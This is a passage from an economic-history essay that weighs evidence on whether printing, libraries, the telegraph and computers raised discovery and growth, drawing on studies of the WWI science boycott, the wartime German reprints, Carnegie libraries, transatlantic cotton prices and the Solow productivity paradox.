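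Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022), in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, question whether scientists and craftsmen in Britain were ever as separate as historians assume. A varied group of people between the two made a living from practical mathematics. They taught it, wrote textbooks or made instruments, and sold their services to navigators, surveyors and bookkeepers. In the discussion-paper version, Kelly and Ó Gráda say that the instrument and watch makers from this group gave Britain a pool of versatile mechanics who could build its increasingly complicated machinery. James Watt, who started out as an instrument maker, fits this description.

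Print was part of this trade, since textbook writers needed publishers and customers. But a navigator bought the textbook, the lessons and the quadrant together, so comparing places with more or fewer practitioners can't show which of the three mattered. The argument is strongest as an answer to a standard objection to Mokyr, that the early textile machines owed nothing to science. The machines owed little to Newton's theories but more to people who could cut accurate gears, a skill that had developed partly to serve astronomers and sailors.

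### The language of progress

Mokyr's claim about attitudes seems the hardest to test, because nobody surveyed opinion in 1700. *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of it in the vocabulary of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. The paper measured how much each volume used the language of science, religion or political economy, and how strongly it was oriented towards progress.

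The languages of science and religion began to separate in the middle of the eighteenth century. During the Enlightenment, progress-oriented language became more common in books that combined science with political economy. From the eighteenth century on, such language also became more common in books that used industrial language, especially those that drew on science and political economy.

These dates are less secure than the size of the collection suggests. In a 2024 version based on 173,031 works, Almelhem and colleagues placed both the separation of science from religion and the rise of progress-oriented industrial writing in the seventeenth century. By the published version, the collection had grown by half and the dates had moved about a century later. With the earlier dates, the change in attitudes could have accompanied the productivity growth that began around 1600. The published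 dates put it at least a century after that growth began, though still before most of the machines. The study now supports Mokyr on what sustained growth better than on what started it. Rising output could also have caused the change in attitudes by persuading writers that progress was possible.

This study uses books as evidence of what their authors believed. It has no comparison between an England with printing and one without, so it can show that belief in progress spread among published authors, but not that printing caused the spread.

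### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen emphasises prices rather than knowledge. In his 2009 book *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, he argues that the famous inventions came from Britain because they were profitable only there. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it was worth spending money to develop machines that saved labour and burned fuel.

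Suppose a spinning machine costs 100 shillings a year to own and run, and saves 150 days of work a year. If spinners earn a shilling a day, the owner saves 150 shillings in wages and gains 50 overall. At half that wage, he saves only 75 shillings and loses 25. A French manufacturer paying the lower wage could therefore read a perfect description of the machine and sensibly decide not to build it. If Allen is right, the knowledge in technical books was available in many countries but went unused wherever labour was cheap.

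Coal became important early. Figures by the historian E. A. Wrigley, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, show that it supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92 per cent in 1850. Before steam, getting more power required more land, because horses need pasture and firewood needs forest. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by 5 per cent per decade between 1800 and 1870 if they allow for the declining importance of land, and by 16 per cent if they don't. Much of the growth in the higher estimate therefore came from coal rather than ingenuity, though people could use coal in this way only after the invention of a good steam engine.

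As Bouscasse and colleagues point out, Allen's theory relies on growth in the seventeenth century to make wages high in the eighteenth. That earlier growth also needs an explanation, and Allen attributes it to English farmers gradually gaining secure rights to their land, which gave them a reason to improve it. Books play no role in this explanation either.

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compared the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s to test several explanations for it. Industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little of this growth. In an earlier version of the paper, the same two factors strongly explained the growth of the textile industry across all 41 counties.

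Allen's argument seems to require high wages, but he was comparing Britain with other countries, and a wage that was low for England could still have been high for France. Manufacturers who already had the machines would also have looked for cheap workers to operate them. Most early cotton mills ran on water power, so textiles are a weak test of whether coal mattered. The finding about literacy is stronger evidence, because it agrees with the French finding even though the two come from different countries and different data. Both count against the idea that printing started industrialisation by teaching ordinary people to read.

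### Skills that books did not carry

People mostly learned mechanical skills from each other. An English apprentice typically spent seven years with a master. The best mechanics, on whom the argument depends, made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the workforce. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), a study of wrights, the craftsmen who built and maintained complicated machinery, supports the view that technical competence mattered much more than schooling and literacy in early industrialisation.

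Workers often carried skills from one country to another. Protestants who fled persecution on the Continent brought their trades to England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Bouscasse and colleagues list these immigrants as a possible reason for growth after 1600. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States. Merchants in Rhode Island had already bought spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. Slater built water-powered machines, largely from memory, and had them running within about a year. British law forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824. The ban makes sense only if these artisans knew things that foreigners could not easily learn from print.

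Famous cases like Slater's can't show what share of technical knowledge travelled this way, and they don't make books irrelevant. Someone in Rhode Island had to know that machine spinning existed and was worth paying for, and writing spreads that kind of news well.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can't sensibly assign each cause a percentage of the Industrial Revolution, because some causes may only work together. If a steam engine needs cheap coal, a skilled mechanic and someone who understands atmospheric pressure, there is no engine without all three, and any one of them could be given all of the credit. Researchers can ask the narrower question of whether more of one cause would have brought more industry if the others had stayed the same.

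The French material offers a way to do this for print. The *Descriptions des Arts et Métiers* came out as separate treatises on particular trades. If the books mattered, then in towns with well-supplied booksellers, trades with a treatise should have advanced faster than trades without one. There should be no such difference if the subscribers mattered and the books only showed where they lived. Comparing trades within one town would also remove the differences between towns in wages, coal and local wealth, which affect every study described above.

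If Allen is right, a machine spreads when it becomes profitable at local prices, however long people have known about it. Testing this would require the costs of particular machines in many places and the dates when people there could first have read about them. If skill was the bottleneck, machines should instead have spread after trained workers arrived. Apprenticeship records and biographies could show whether inventors learned from a master, from books, or from both.

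The Dutch Republic had a large book trade, strong science and high wages, but little coal of its own. According to national accounts reconstructed by historians, Holland's income per person peaked in the 1590s and made no real gains for almost two centuries. Books and educated readers were evidently not enough to sustain growth there. This does not show that the Dutch needed coal, because they also fought several expensive wars and lost trade to their larger neighbours.

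## Does easier access to knowledge lead to more discoveries?

Mokyr's account of industrialisation and Eisenstein's account of science both include a step in which easier access to existing knowledge leads someone to discover something new. Early modern records can't show this happening, but twentieth-century records are good enough to test the idea. Wars, library grants and computer networks changed what some researchers could read and left others almost unaffected, and journals and patents record what both groups went on to produce.

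### Cut off from German science

The First World War interrupted scientists' access to research from enemy countries, with Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and Britain, France and later the United States on the other. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the interruption using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it.

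Contact remained limited after the war because Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926, keeping them out of scientific associations and most conferences. Germany sent 70 mathematicians to the last international congress before the war and none to those in 1920 and 1924. In scientific papers, the share of references to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 per cent. The drop is better explained by scientists not knowing about the research than by their refusing to cite it, because they went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before.

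Before the First World War, some fields relied more than others on research from countries that would become enemies. Among American biochemists' references to leading research, 32 per cent were to work from those countries, mostly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. Iaria and colleagues used such differences to compare 8,734 university scientists, counting each one's papers in 160 top journals every year from 1905 to 1930. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by 33 per cent relative to the biologists', or 0.15 papers per person per year. Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, published 55 per cent less than they would have had they relied only on leading research from home.

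Access to the best work mattered most. Scientists who lost access to the most-cited 1 per cent of papers suffered at least twice the decline of those who lost access to the top 3 per cent. They also produced fewer of the papers that later led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific words. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents. One such word, "magnetron", first appeared in these journals in the title of a 1923 paper and was used in 997 later patents.

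Most of the war's other disruptions to science don't explain the pattern. Iaria and colleagues matched the scientists in their data to more than 6,500 obituaries and found that those who had relied on foreign research were no more likely to have died. The results also hold without chemists, many of whom were making poison gas, and within the United States, where there was no fighting.

Two findings are harder to explain by access alone. First, scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also published less, though their decline was about half as large as that of scientists who had relied on enemy research. The smaller decline could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two, since a gap this size would arise about 14 times in 100 if the two losses were equal. Foreign journals of all kinds arrived late, so the smaller decline may still be an effect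 of access, or the war may have hurt internationally minded fields in some other way. Second, the scientists who had relied on enemy research had not caught up by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war. Perhaps they had lost contacts and students that prompt delivery of journals could not replace.

### Cheap German books in wartime America

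In 1942 the American government gave its scientists access to German research by seizing German-owned copyrights and licensing American publishers to sell exact reprints of the books. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, traced all 334 mathematics and chemistry books in the programme. Their average price fell by 25 per cent, from about 41 dollars. The price of Beilstein's multi-volume handbook of organic chemistry fell from 2,000 dollars to 400, and its American publisher sold more than 600 sets.

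The reprints were sold in the United States, so authors writing in English should have gained more than authors writing in other languages. Before 1942 the average reprinted book received about 0.26 citations a year from new English-language publications. Afterwards it received 0.57, while citations from other languages rose only from 0.30 to 0.39. But American science was growing quickly, so American scientists would have cited more of everything anyway. Biasi and Moser therefore made the same comparison for German-language books from Switzerland, which the programme could not cover because the Swiss were neutral, and subtracted the result. That left 0.20 extra citations per book per year, a rise of 67 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) gives the same figure for the published article. The estimate is imprecise, since the margin of error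 runs from a rise of about 10 per cent to one of 125 per cent and the comparison group contains only 39 Swiss books.

The link with price is more persuasive. For every 10 per cent cut in a book's price, English-language citations rose by 45 per cent of their earlier level, while citations of books whose price stayed the same did not measurably increase. If wartime interest in German chemistry had caused the increase, citations of those books should have risen too. Publishers might have made the biggest cuts to books they expected to have the most readers, but Biasi and Moser found almost no relation between the size of a cut and how often foreign authors had already cited the book.

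Libraries probably account for much of the effect. By 1956 rich and poor libraries alike held the reprints, while the Swiss books were concentrated in two wealthy research libraries, at Yale and in Chicago. Before 1942 most of the mathematicians who cited the German books worked in the Northeast or Chicago, but later citations also came from the South and West. The published version, *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser 2021), attributes the gains to scientists at less affluent institutions. The gains came slowly. Of the 127 reprinted books in Stanford's library with surviving loan slips, readers had borrowed only two by 1941, and the number of books borrowed for the first time did not peak until about 1955.

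Mathematicians gained much more from the reprints than chemists did. English-language citations to the average mathematics reprint rose from 0.20 a year before 1942 to 1.89 in 1956, while those to the average chemistry reprint rose from 0.24 to 0.47. Unlike mathematicians, chemists need laboratories as well as books.

A citation shows only that somebody used a book. Biasi and Moser have two other measures that come closer to measuring discovery. American patents that drew on the reprinted books rose by 15 per cent, and universities within 25 miles of a library with the reprints later awarded more than twice as many mathematics doctorates as universities farther away. I trust the geographical results less than the others. In the similar analysis of citations, 87 of the 101 places were within 25 miles of a reprint, leaving only 14 for comparison, and libraries that bought many new books probably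 served universities that were growing anyway.

### Libraries for inventors

Between 1883 and 1919 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries in American towns. Towns that wanted a library were probably more ambitious than towns that didn't, so comparing the two would be misleading. *Knowledge Access* (Berkes and Nencka, 2020) instead compares towns that built a library with towns that qualified for a grant and applied, but never built one. The comparison towns had preliminary approval for construction and then rejected Carnegie's offer, according to an earlier version of the research, *'Novel' Ideas* (Berkes and Nencka, 2019). In the twenty years after the libraries were built, patenting in the towns that had them rose by 7 to 11 per cent.

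The towns that backed out are a good comparison group, because they too had wanted a library enough to apply. But Carnegie expected a town to provide the site and pay for the upkeep. A council that backed out may have been short of money or divided, and either problem could also have discouraged inventors. A library was also a warm place to meet people, so the books may not explain the whole effect.

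Patent libraries offer a narrower test, because they supplied technical information and little else. A patent applies equally across the country, but before the internet, inventors could search the full collection only at the Patent Office's headquarters or a few designated libraries. The Office greatly expanded this network between 1975 and 1997. Economists who compared the areas around new patent libraries with similar areas found that local patenting rose by roughly as much as it did after a Carnegie library opened. Inventors near the new libraries also drew more on ideas from outside their region, as one would expect if reading patents helped them.

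### Networks and an experiment on Wikipedia

BITNET, an early computer network, connected universities from 1981 and let their staff exchange messages and files. Universities joined at different times, so in *Restructuring Research* (2008) Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb could compare pairs before and after both were connected. Connected pairs wrote more engineering papers together. Middle-ranking universities gained most, especially those close to a leading one. Waverly Ding and colleagues later found that BITNET also raised the individual output of life scientists, with larger gains for women and for scientists outside the elite universities.

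Online access to publications seems to have had similar effects. *Digital Access to Knowledge and Women in Science* (Carpentier, Cuntz and colleagues, 2025) finds that a digital-access programme increased women's research output, most of all in countries where women lag furthest behind men in education.

In all these cases a librarian, a town council or a university chose who would get access. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley avoided that problem in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2018). They commissioned encyclopedia articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, put a random half online and held back the rest. Where an article was published, later journal papers on its topic used more of its wording, and the research it cited received more citations. Because the topics were chosen at random, this is the cleanest evidence that a free summary changes what scientists write,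 though the trial was not designed to show whether they write more.

### The results side by side

A scientist who loses a third of her output needs a 50 per cent rise to recover it, so percentages understate losses relative to gains. Log points put both on the same scale. The table leaves out the studies of networks and Wikipedia, whose main outcomes were collaboration and wording.

| Change in access | Who is compared with whom | Outcome | Change | Log points |
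|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of enemy research after 1914 | American biochemists with American biologists | Papers in top journals | −33% | −0.40 |
| The same | Italian physicists with scientists who relied on leading research from home | Papers in top journals | −55% | −0.80 |
| German books 25% cheaper from 1942 | English-language authors with others, for German and Swiss books | Citations to the books | +67% | +0.51 |
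| The same | Patents after the reprints with earlier ones, allowing for other trends | Patents using the books | +15% | +0.14 |
| New Carnegie library | Towns that built with towns that turned down the grant | Patents over 20 years | +7% to +11% | +0.07 to +0.10 |

The effects are smaller for inventors than for scientists. Few inventors depend on the latest publications as much as an Italian physicist did in 1914, and small-town libraries held little of the frontier research that Iaria and colleagues found to matter most. The large rise in citations to reprinted books also started from a very low level. If all 283 books in the main sample had the same rise, it would mean about 57 extra publications a year, a tiny share of American publications in mathematics and chemistry.

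### New discoveries or moved ones?

The gap between two groups can be larger or smaller than the overall gain, as with towns that had presses and towns that didn't. Suppose two groups of scientists each publish 100 papers a year, and then one group gets a better library.

| | Group with the library | Group without it | Measured gain | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first group takes some of the second group's topics | 120 | 90 | 33% | 5% |
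| The second group learns from the first group's papers | 120 | 110 | 9% | 15% |

The same 20 extra papers look like a large effect in one case and a small effect in the other, and the measured effect is larger in the case where the real effect is smaller.

Several of the results could include some movement of this kind. Top journals have limited space, so when American biochemists published less, others may have filled the pages. Nobel nominations are limited too, since the people invited to nominate will nominate somebody. Wikipedia may have drawn scientists from topics without an article to topics with one. An inventor may have moved to a town because it had a library, in which case the town gained patents that another town lost.

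American authors may simply have cited the reprinted books in place of something else. They don't seem to have dropped the Swiss books, which also gained English-language citations relative to citations in other languages. Biasi and Moser also looked for substitutes among the books that Amazon's customers bought together with the four most-cited mathematics reprints, and nearly all of those books had first appeared after 1942. That is weak evidence, because a modern bookshop's recommendations would favour newer books anyway. Places more than 50 miles from a library with the reprints showed no gain in citations, and some of the estimates for them are negative. Citations may have shifted from these places to ones nearer the libraries, but the negative estimates could also be noise.

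The wartime boycott is the best evidence that access creates discoveries. Iaria and colleagues followed the same people before and after 1914, so their result doesn't depend on scientists moving. Both sides lost access at once, so it is hard to see who else could have made the missing discoveries. The scientists who were cut off also introduced fewer new scientific words, which, unlike journal pages, aren't limited in number.

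Other features of these studies make the effects look too small. American biologists relied less on German research than biochemists did, but they still lost some access to it, so comparing the two groups misses the loss they shared. When a mathematician in Oregon proved a theorem with the help of a cheap reprint, a mathematician in France could use the theorem without owning the book. Biasi and Moser also counted only citations to the German originals. The English translation of one of them, Courant and Hilbert's textbook on mathematical physics, had more than 16,000 citations by 2016, and cheap reprints may have helped create demand for it.

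### What this suggests about printing

Dutch book prices fell by two-thirds in the first fifty years of printing, while the wartime reprints cut prices by 25 per cent. If each 10 per cent cut still added the same number of citations, a two-thirds fall would make scholars use the average book about four times as much. This extrapolates far from an estimate based on the 1940s, and it describes the use of books, not discoveries. Patents that drew on the reprints rose by much less than citations did.

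Excluding the Italian physicists, who were an extreme case, the results closest to discovery range from 0.07 log points for the Carnegie libraries to the 0.40 that American biochemists lost. If printing had a similar effect on the people it reached, and the gain took a century to arrive, their output would have grown 0.07 to 0.40 percentage points a year faster during that century. Better record-keeping before 1450 could hide a change of 0.46 points a year in the count of scientists from Wikipedia, so an effect in this range is compatible with that study's steady curve, even though it would have mattered a good deal to the scholars.

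Easier access to knowledge may have increased discoveries less in the fifteenth century than in the twentieth. The scientists of 1914 had salaries, laboratories and colleagues, and needed only the latest results. When journals stopped arriving that year, the most productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the rest. This suggests that access helps most where there are already capable people to use it, and there were few of them in 1480. Early printers also published mainly old texts, so their books were more like the reprints than the journals.

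The effect of printing could also have been larger than in these studies, which mostly follow people who were already scientists or towns that already had inventors. Cheap books may have mattered more by creating new scholars than by helping existing ones. The extra mathematics doctorates near the reprints and the gains from BITNET outside the elite universities are some evidence of this.

None of the studies covers more than about thirty years after the change in access, which is a short time for telling a one-time increase from a lasting rise in the growth rate. The reprint data come closest to separating the two. After the war, English-language citations to the reprints pulled ahead of citations to the Swiss books. The lead was about 0.6 citations a year per book by the mid-1950s and a little under 0.5 in 1969–70. Cheaper access raised the use of these books, and the increase lasted but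 did not keep growing.

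## Did the telegraph, the computer and the internet raise economic growth?

Scientists and inventors are a small part of any workforce, and most of the people who paid for telegrams and computers were in business. If these technologies changed national growth rates, they therefore did so mainly through trade, factories and offices. The best evidence on the telegraph concerns cotton. Computers are far better documented, but economists have argued for almost forty years about what the figures mean.

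### Cotton prices by cable

Until 1866, news of Liverpool cotton prices reached New York by steamship and was usually about ten days old. When demand rose in Liverpool in the autumn of 1865, New York prices did not jump until a ship brought the news on 9 October, according to LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018). Merchants then exported an unusually large amount of cotton.

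Engineers had failed four times since 1857 to lay a lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and few people still expected success when the fifth attempt worked on 28 July 1866. Nobody could have planned around that date, so the cable makes a good natural experiment. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, compared the year before the cable with the year after, using daily market reports from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury*.

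| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of news between the two ports (working days) | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Cotton shipped from New York to Liverpool (bales) | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35 per cent and its variance by 93 per cent. Cotton was about a quarter cheaper in the second year, so the gap shrank only from 16 to 14 per cent of the New York price. But shippers charged mostly by weight, so the gap in pence better measures what kept the two prices apart. The fall in variance is also much too large to come from cheaper cotton.

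The American Civil War had ended only in April 1865, and the cotton trade might have become steadier as it recovered, even without a cable. Steinwender therefore also studied delays caused by storms. Before the cable, each extra day that a storm delayed a steamship raised deviations between the two prices by 23 per cent. The gap also widened again whenever the cable broke.

To turn price gaps into a loss, she used a formula for the smallest loss that a given day's gap implies:

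loss ≥ (price gap)² / 2(b_D + b_S)

Here the gap is the price difference that remains after transport costs, and b_D and b_S measure how steeply buyers' and sellers' prices change with quantity. Because the gap is squared, an unsteady gap causes a larger loss than a steady one with the same average. A gap of 2 pence on two successive days gives 4 + 4 = 8, while a gap of 4 pence followed by none gives 16. About three-quarters of the estimated gain comes from steadier gaps, because merchants sent cotton in the weeks when mills wanted it most.

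The total gain was about 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, with a margin of error from 4 to 13 per cent. If the other cotton ports gained as much as New York, the gain equalled 3 per cent of all American exports. If exports were 6 per cent of national income, the cable made Americans and their customers better off by about 0.2 per cent of American income, which is a lot for one cable but less than an ordinary year's growth. This kind of gain also could not keep growing, because once news took about a day, a faster cable could save at most that day.

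Steinwender's estimate leaves out benefits that took longer to appear. Over the next five years Liverpool's stocks of cotton fell by about half, which reduced warehouse costs, and merchants began to trade contracts for cotton still at sea.

### What a telegram could describe

A telegram could carry words but not a sample of cloth. *Spinning the Web* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2018) uses this limit to study how the telegraph affected Britain's cotton exports to 72 countries between 1845 and 1880. A buyer could order yarn with a single number for its fineness, while plain cloth needed several details, such as the weave and the measurements. Printed designs were too hard to describe in words, so merchants kept sending samples by post. Consistent with this, telegraph codebooks of the time had codes for the fineness of yarn and the dimensions of plain cloth but none for how a cloth should be printed.

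Telegraph companies had reasons to connect promising markets first, so Juhász and Steinwender used the roughness of the sea floor as an instrument for telegraph connections. A cable hanging between two underwater peaks was likely to snap, and engineers could not map the bottom in detail. The average connection raised the quantity of yarn a country imported by an estimated 10.6 per cent and the quantity of plain cloth by 5.0 per cent. The estimate for finished cloth is 1.2 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

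The effects on the value of trade were smaller than those on its quantity, and not significant. The pattern across the three products is more convincing than any one number, because a general boom in a country's trade should have raised its imports of printed cloth too. Faster mail also did not favour yarn, as it would have if yarn buyers simply responded more strongly to any reduction in the cost of trading.

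Countries with an early telegraph connection later built more mechanised spinning mills. They bought the machines from Britain, and merchants who had learned the business by importing yarn often ran the mills. In Bombay, between 28 and 46 per cent of mill managers shared names with merchants in trade directories. Messages alone were not enough to move an industry abroad. Similarly, Rhode Island's merchants could not get their spinning machines to work before Slater arrived.

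This is evidence that the telegraph helped poorer countries copy a technique Britain already had, a gain that ends once they have copied it. Neither study measures whether the telegraph changed the growth of national income.

### Solow and the missing computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers since the 1950s, but output per hour of work was growing about half as fast as it had in the quarter-century after the Second World War.

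Economists have answered him with growth accounting, which weights the growth in each kind of equipment by the share of national income it earns. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for the United States between 1974 and 1990. Firms' stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8 per cent a year, but hardware earned only 1.0 per cent of national income, so it added 0.29 percentage points to annual growth. Software and communications equipment added about 0.12 points each. The makers of computers and chips also became much more productive, which added 0.17 points. The total is 0.69 points a year, or 30 per cent of the growth in income per person.

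So computers were in the statistics when Solow was writing, and Crafts argues that the real paradox is that economists had expected more from such a small part of the economy.

Then growth picked up. The table breaks down the growth of American output per hour, using Oliner and Sichel's later estimates as presented in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003).

| Source of growth (percentage points a year) | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
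|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More of other kinds of capital per worker | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Higher productivity in making information technology | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Higher productivity elsewhere | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Between the second period and the third, growth rose by 0.89 points and the two contributions from information technology rose by 0.92 points. On these figures, computers account for all of the acceleration. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got a smaller total, 1.07 points a year for 1995–98. They counted the use of household goods such as cars as part of national income, which lowers computers' share of that income. They still found that the contribution of computer capital nearly doubled.

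The table makes me less sure that computers deserve all the credit, because other capital contributed less after 1990 than before. If firms were buying computers in place of other machines, some of the growth attributed to computers would have happened without them. Growth accounting does not adjust for this, as Crafts acknowledges, so its figures are gross contributions.

The other doubtful feature is productivity growth outside the computer industry. Estimates from 2001 showed it rising from 0.51 points a year before 1996 to 1.13 afterwards, and many economists took this as a sign that computers were making their users more productive in ways that the price of a computer did not reflect. In the later estimates, it is lower after 1995 than in the five years before. Although the later estimates include the recession year of 2001 and define the category a little differently, the reversal suggests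 that the original finding was not secure.

### After the surge

The acceleration lasted nine years. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel extended the series and found that output per hour grew by about 1.6 per cent a year from 1974 to 1995, 3.1 per cent from 1995 to 2004, and 1.6 per cent again from 2004 to 2012. The contribution of information technology rose from roughly 0.8 points a year to 1.5, then fell to 0.6, which was still a large part of growth.

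Growth stayed at or below that rate until the pandemic. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it averaged around 2 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, and a little more from 2023. The quarters of 2026 published so far can't change a six-year average much, and the Bureau often revises them. Recent growth has therefore been faster than in the 2010s, but still much slower than in 1995–2004.

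The internet reached the public during the surge, and growth accounting can't separate its effect from that of the computers and software it connected. Nina Czernich and three colleagues tried to do so in *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (2011), using data on rich countries from 1996 to 2007. Their instrument for broadband adoption was each country's existing telephone and cable-television networks, which made broadband cheaper to install. They estimated that a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people with broadband increased annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

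That estimate seems too large. By 2007 about a fifth of people in these countries had a broadband subscription, so it would imply 2 to 3 percentage points of extra growth a year, about as much as they grew in total. Countries with good cable networks in the 1990s may also have had other advantages that helped them grow.

### Steam, electricity and computers

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving for a long time and spreads to many industries. Crafts applied the same accounting to three such technologies.

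| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (points a year) | Share of growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, including railways (Britain) | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 3.8% |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 | 2.4% |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 23.6% |
| Electricity (United States) | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28.2% |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47.0% |
| Information technology (United States) | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30.4% |
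| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 54.6% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56.3% |

Steam was surprisingly slow to raise growth. Watt patented his engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam engines supplied no more power in Britain than water wheels did. Early engines burned so much coal that they were expensive to run. For a given amount of work, engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5. When Crafts extended the series to 1910, he found that steam contributed most to growth between 1850 and 1870, at 0.38 percentage points a year. The abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

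The share of growth due to information technology (last column) almost doubled between 1974–90 and 1991–95, but the technology's contribution rose by only 0.10 points. The share jumped because income per person was growing more slowly for other reasons.

The comparison also favours computers, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for the machines' growing power and nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. British statisticians still used older methods, which showed computer prices falling 7 to 9 percentage points a year more slowly. Those methods would reduce the contribution of computers before 1995 by nearly 0.2 points a year, to a level close to electricity's but still well above steam's.

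### Reorganising the factory

The economic historian Paul David offered the best-known explanation for the delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he compared computers with electric motors, which spread slowly through factories after the first public power stations opened in the early 1880s. In a steam-powered mill, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The first owners to switch to electricity often replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

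The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. They could also put up lighter, single-story buildings, because the structure no longer had to support a shaft. These changes required new buildings and new habits, so owners waited until their old plants wore out.

The evidence that electric motors raised productivity growth in the 1920s is fairly good. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year in the 1920s. Paul David and Gavin Wright found that it accelerated most in the industries that had gone furthest in giving each machine its own motor, and they attributed 2.4 percentage points of the rise to this change. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the economy, so the change added about 0.7 points to national productivity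 growth, which was most of electricity's contribution in that decade. The 2.4-point estimate is probably somewhat high, because industries that were modernising for other reasons may also have bought more motors.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compared American and British factories and saw signs that computers would soon speed up productivity growth. Faster growth did follow, and lasted about five years. Studies of individual companies also support the parallel. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms gained from computers some years after buying them, once they had reorganised their work. But across whole industries, Stiroh found no sign that investment in computers raised productivity between 1974 and 1991.

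The examples of steam and electricity don't show how long computers should take to raise growth. Crafts gives a lag of about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. If the lag for computers is 40 or 50 years, the growth surge of 1995–2004 was the expected gain, and it is over. Someone who thinks the main gain is still to come can always propose a longer lag.

### Investment that nobody counts

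In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how reorganisation distorts productivity statistics. For example, a firm with 100 workers might make 100 units a year. It buys computers, and ten of the workers spend a year redesigning procedures and retraining their colleagues. The firm makes 90 units that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The next year all 100 workers are back in production, using the new procedures, and make 115 units, so measured productivity rises by 28 per cent. If national accountants treated the new procedures as an investment, like a building, they would record no fall in the first year and a smaller rise in the second.

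The three economists estimated the size of this hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm with a million dollars' worth of software at several million dollars more than a similar firm without it, the difference may reflect the procedures and skills that go with the software. After counting such assets, they estimated that the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure.

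Investors may also value a software-heavy firm highly because it has few competitors, in which case the method counts monopoly profits as useful investment. Even if the correction is right, it adds a little under 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, assuming the 15.9 per cent built up evenly over forty years. That would be a substantial gain, but not enough to restore the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s.

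### Free goods

National income counts what people pay. A family that once bought a printed encyclopedia and now reads Wikipedia has far more to read at a lower cost, but its spending on encyclopedias no longer contributes to national income because it has fallen to zero. In a 2019 article, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to value such goods by asking Americans how much money they would want in return for giving one up. The median answer was about 17,500 dollars a year for search engines and about 8,400 for email.

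Multiplied by some 250 million adults, the figure for search engines comes to more than $4 trillion a year. But this doesn't help much to explain why growth slowed after 2004, because the uncounted benefits would have had to grow faster after 2004 than before. Google opened in 1998, and most American adults were already online by 2004.

Syverson, who helped to develop the J-curve argument, made the fullest case against this explanation in a 2017 article. He calculated that if output per hour had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, Americans would have produced at least 2.7 trillion dollars more in 2015, far more than estimates at the time of the value of free digital benefits. Growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, and it had slowed no more in the places where people used digital technology most, although uncounted websites should have caused a bigger shortfall there.

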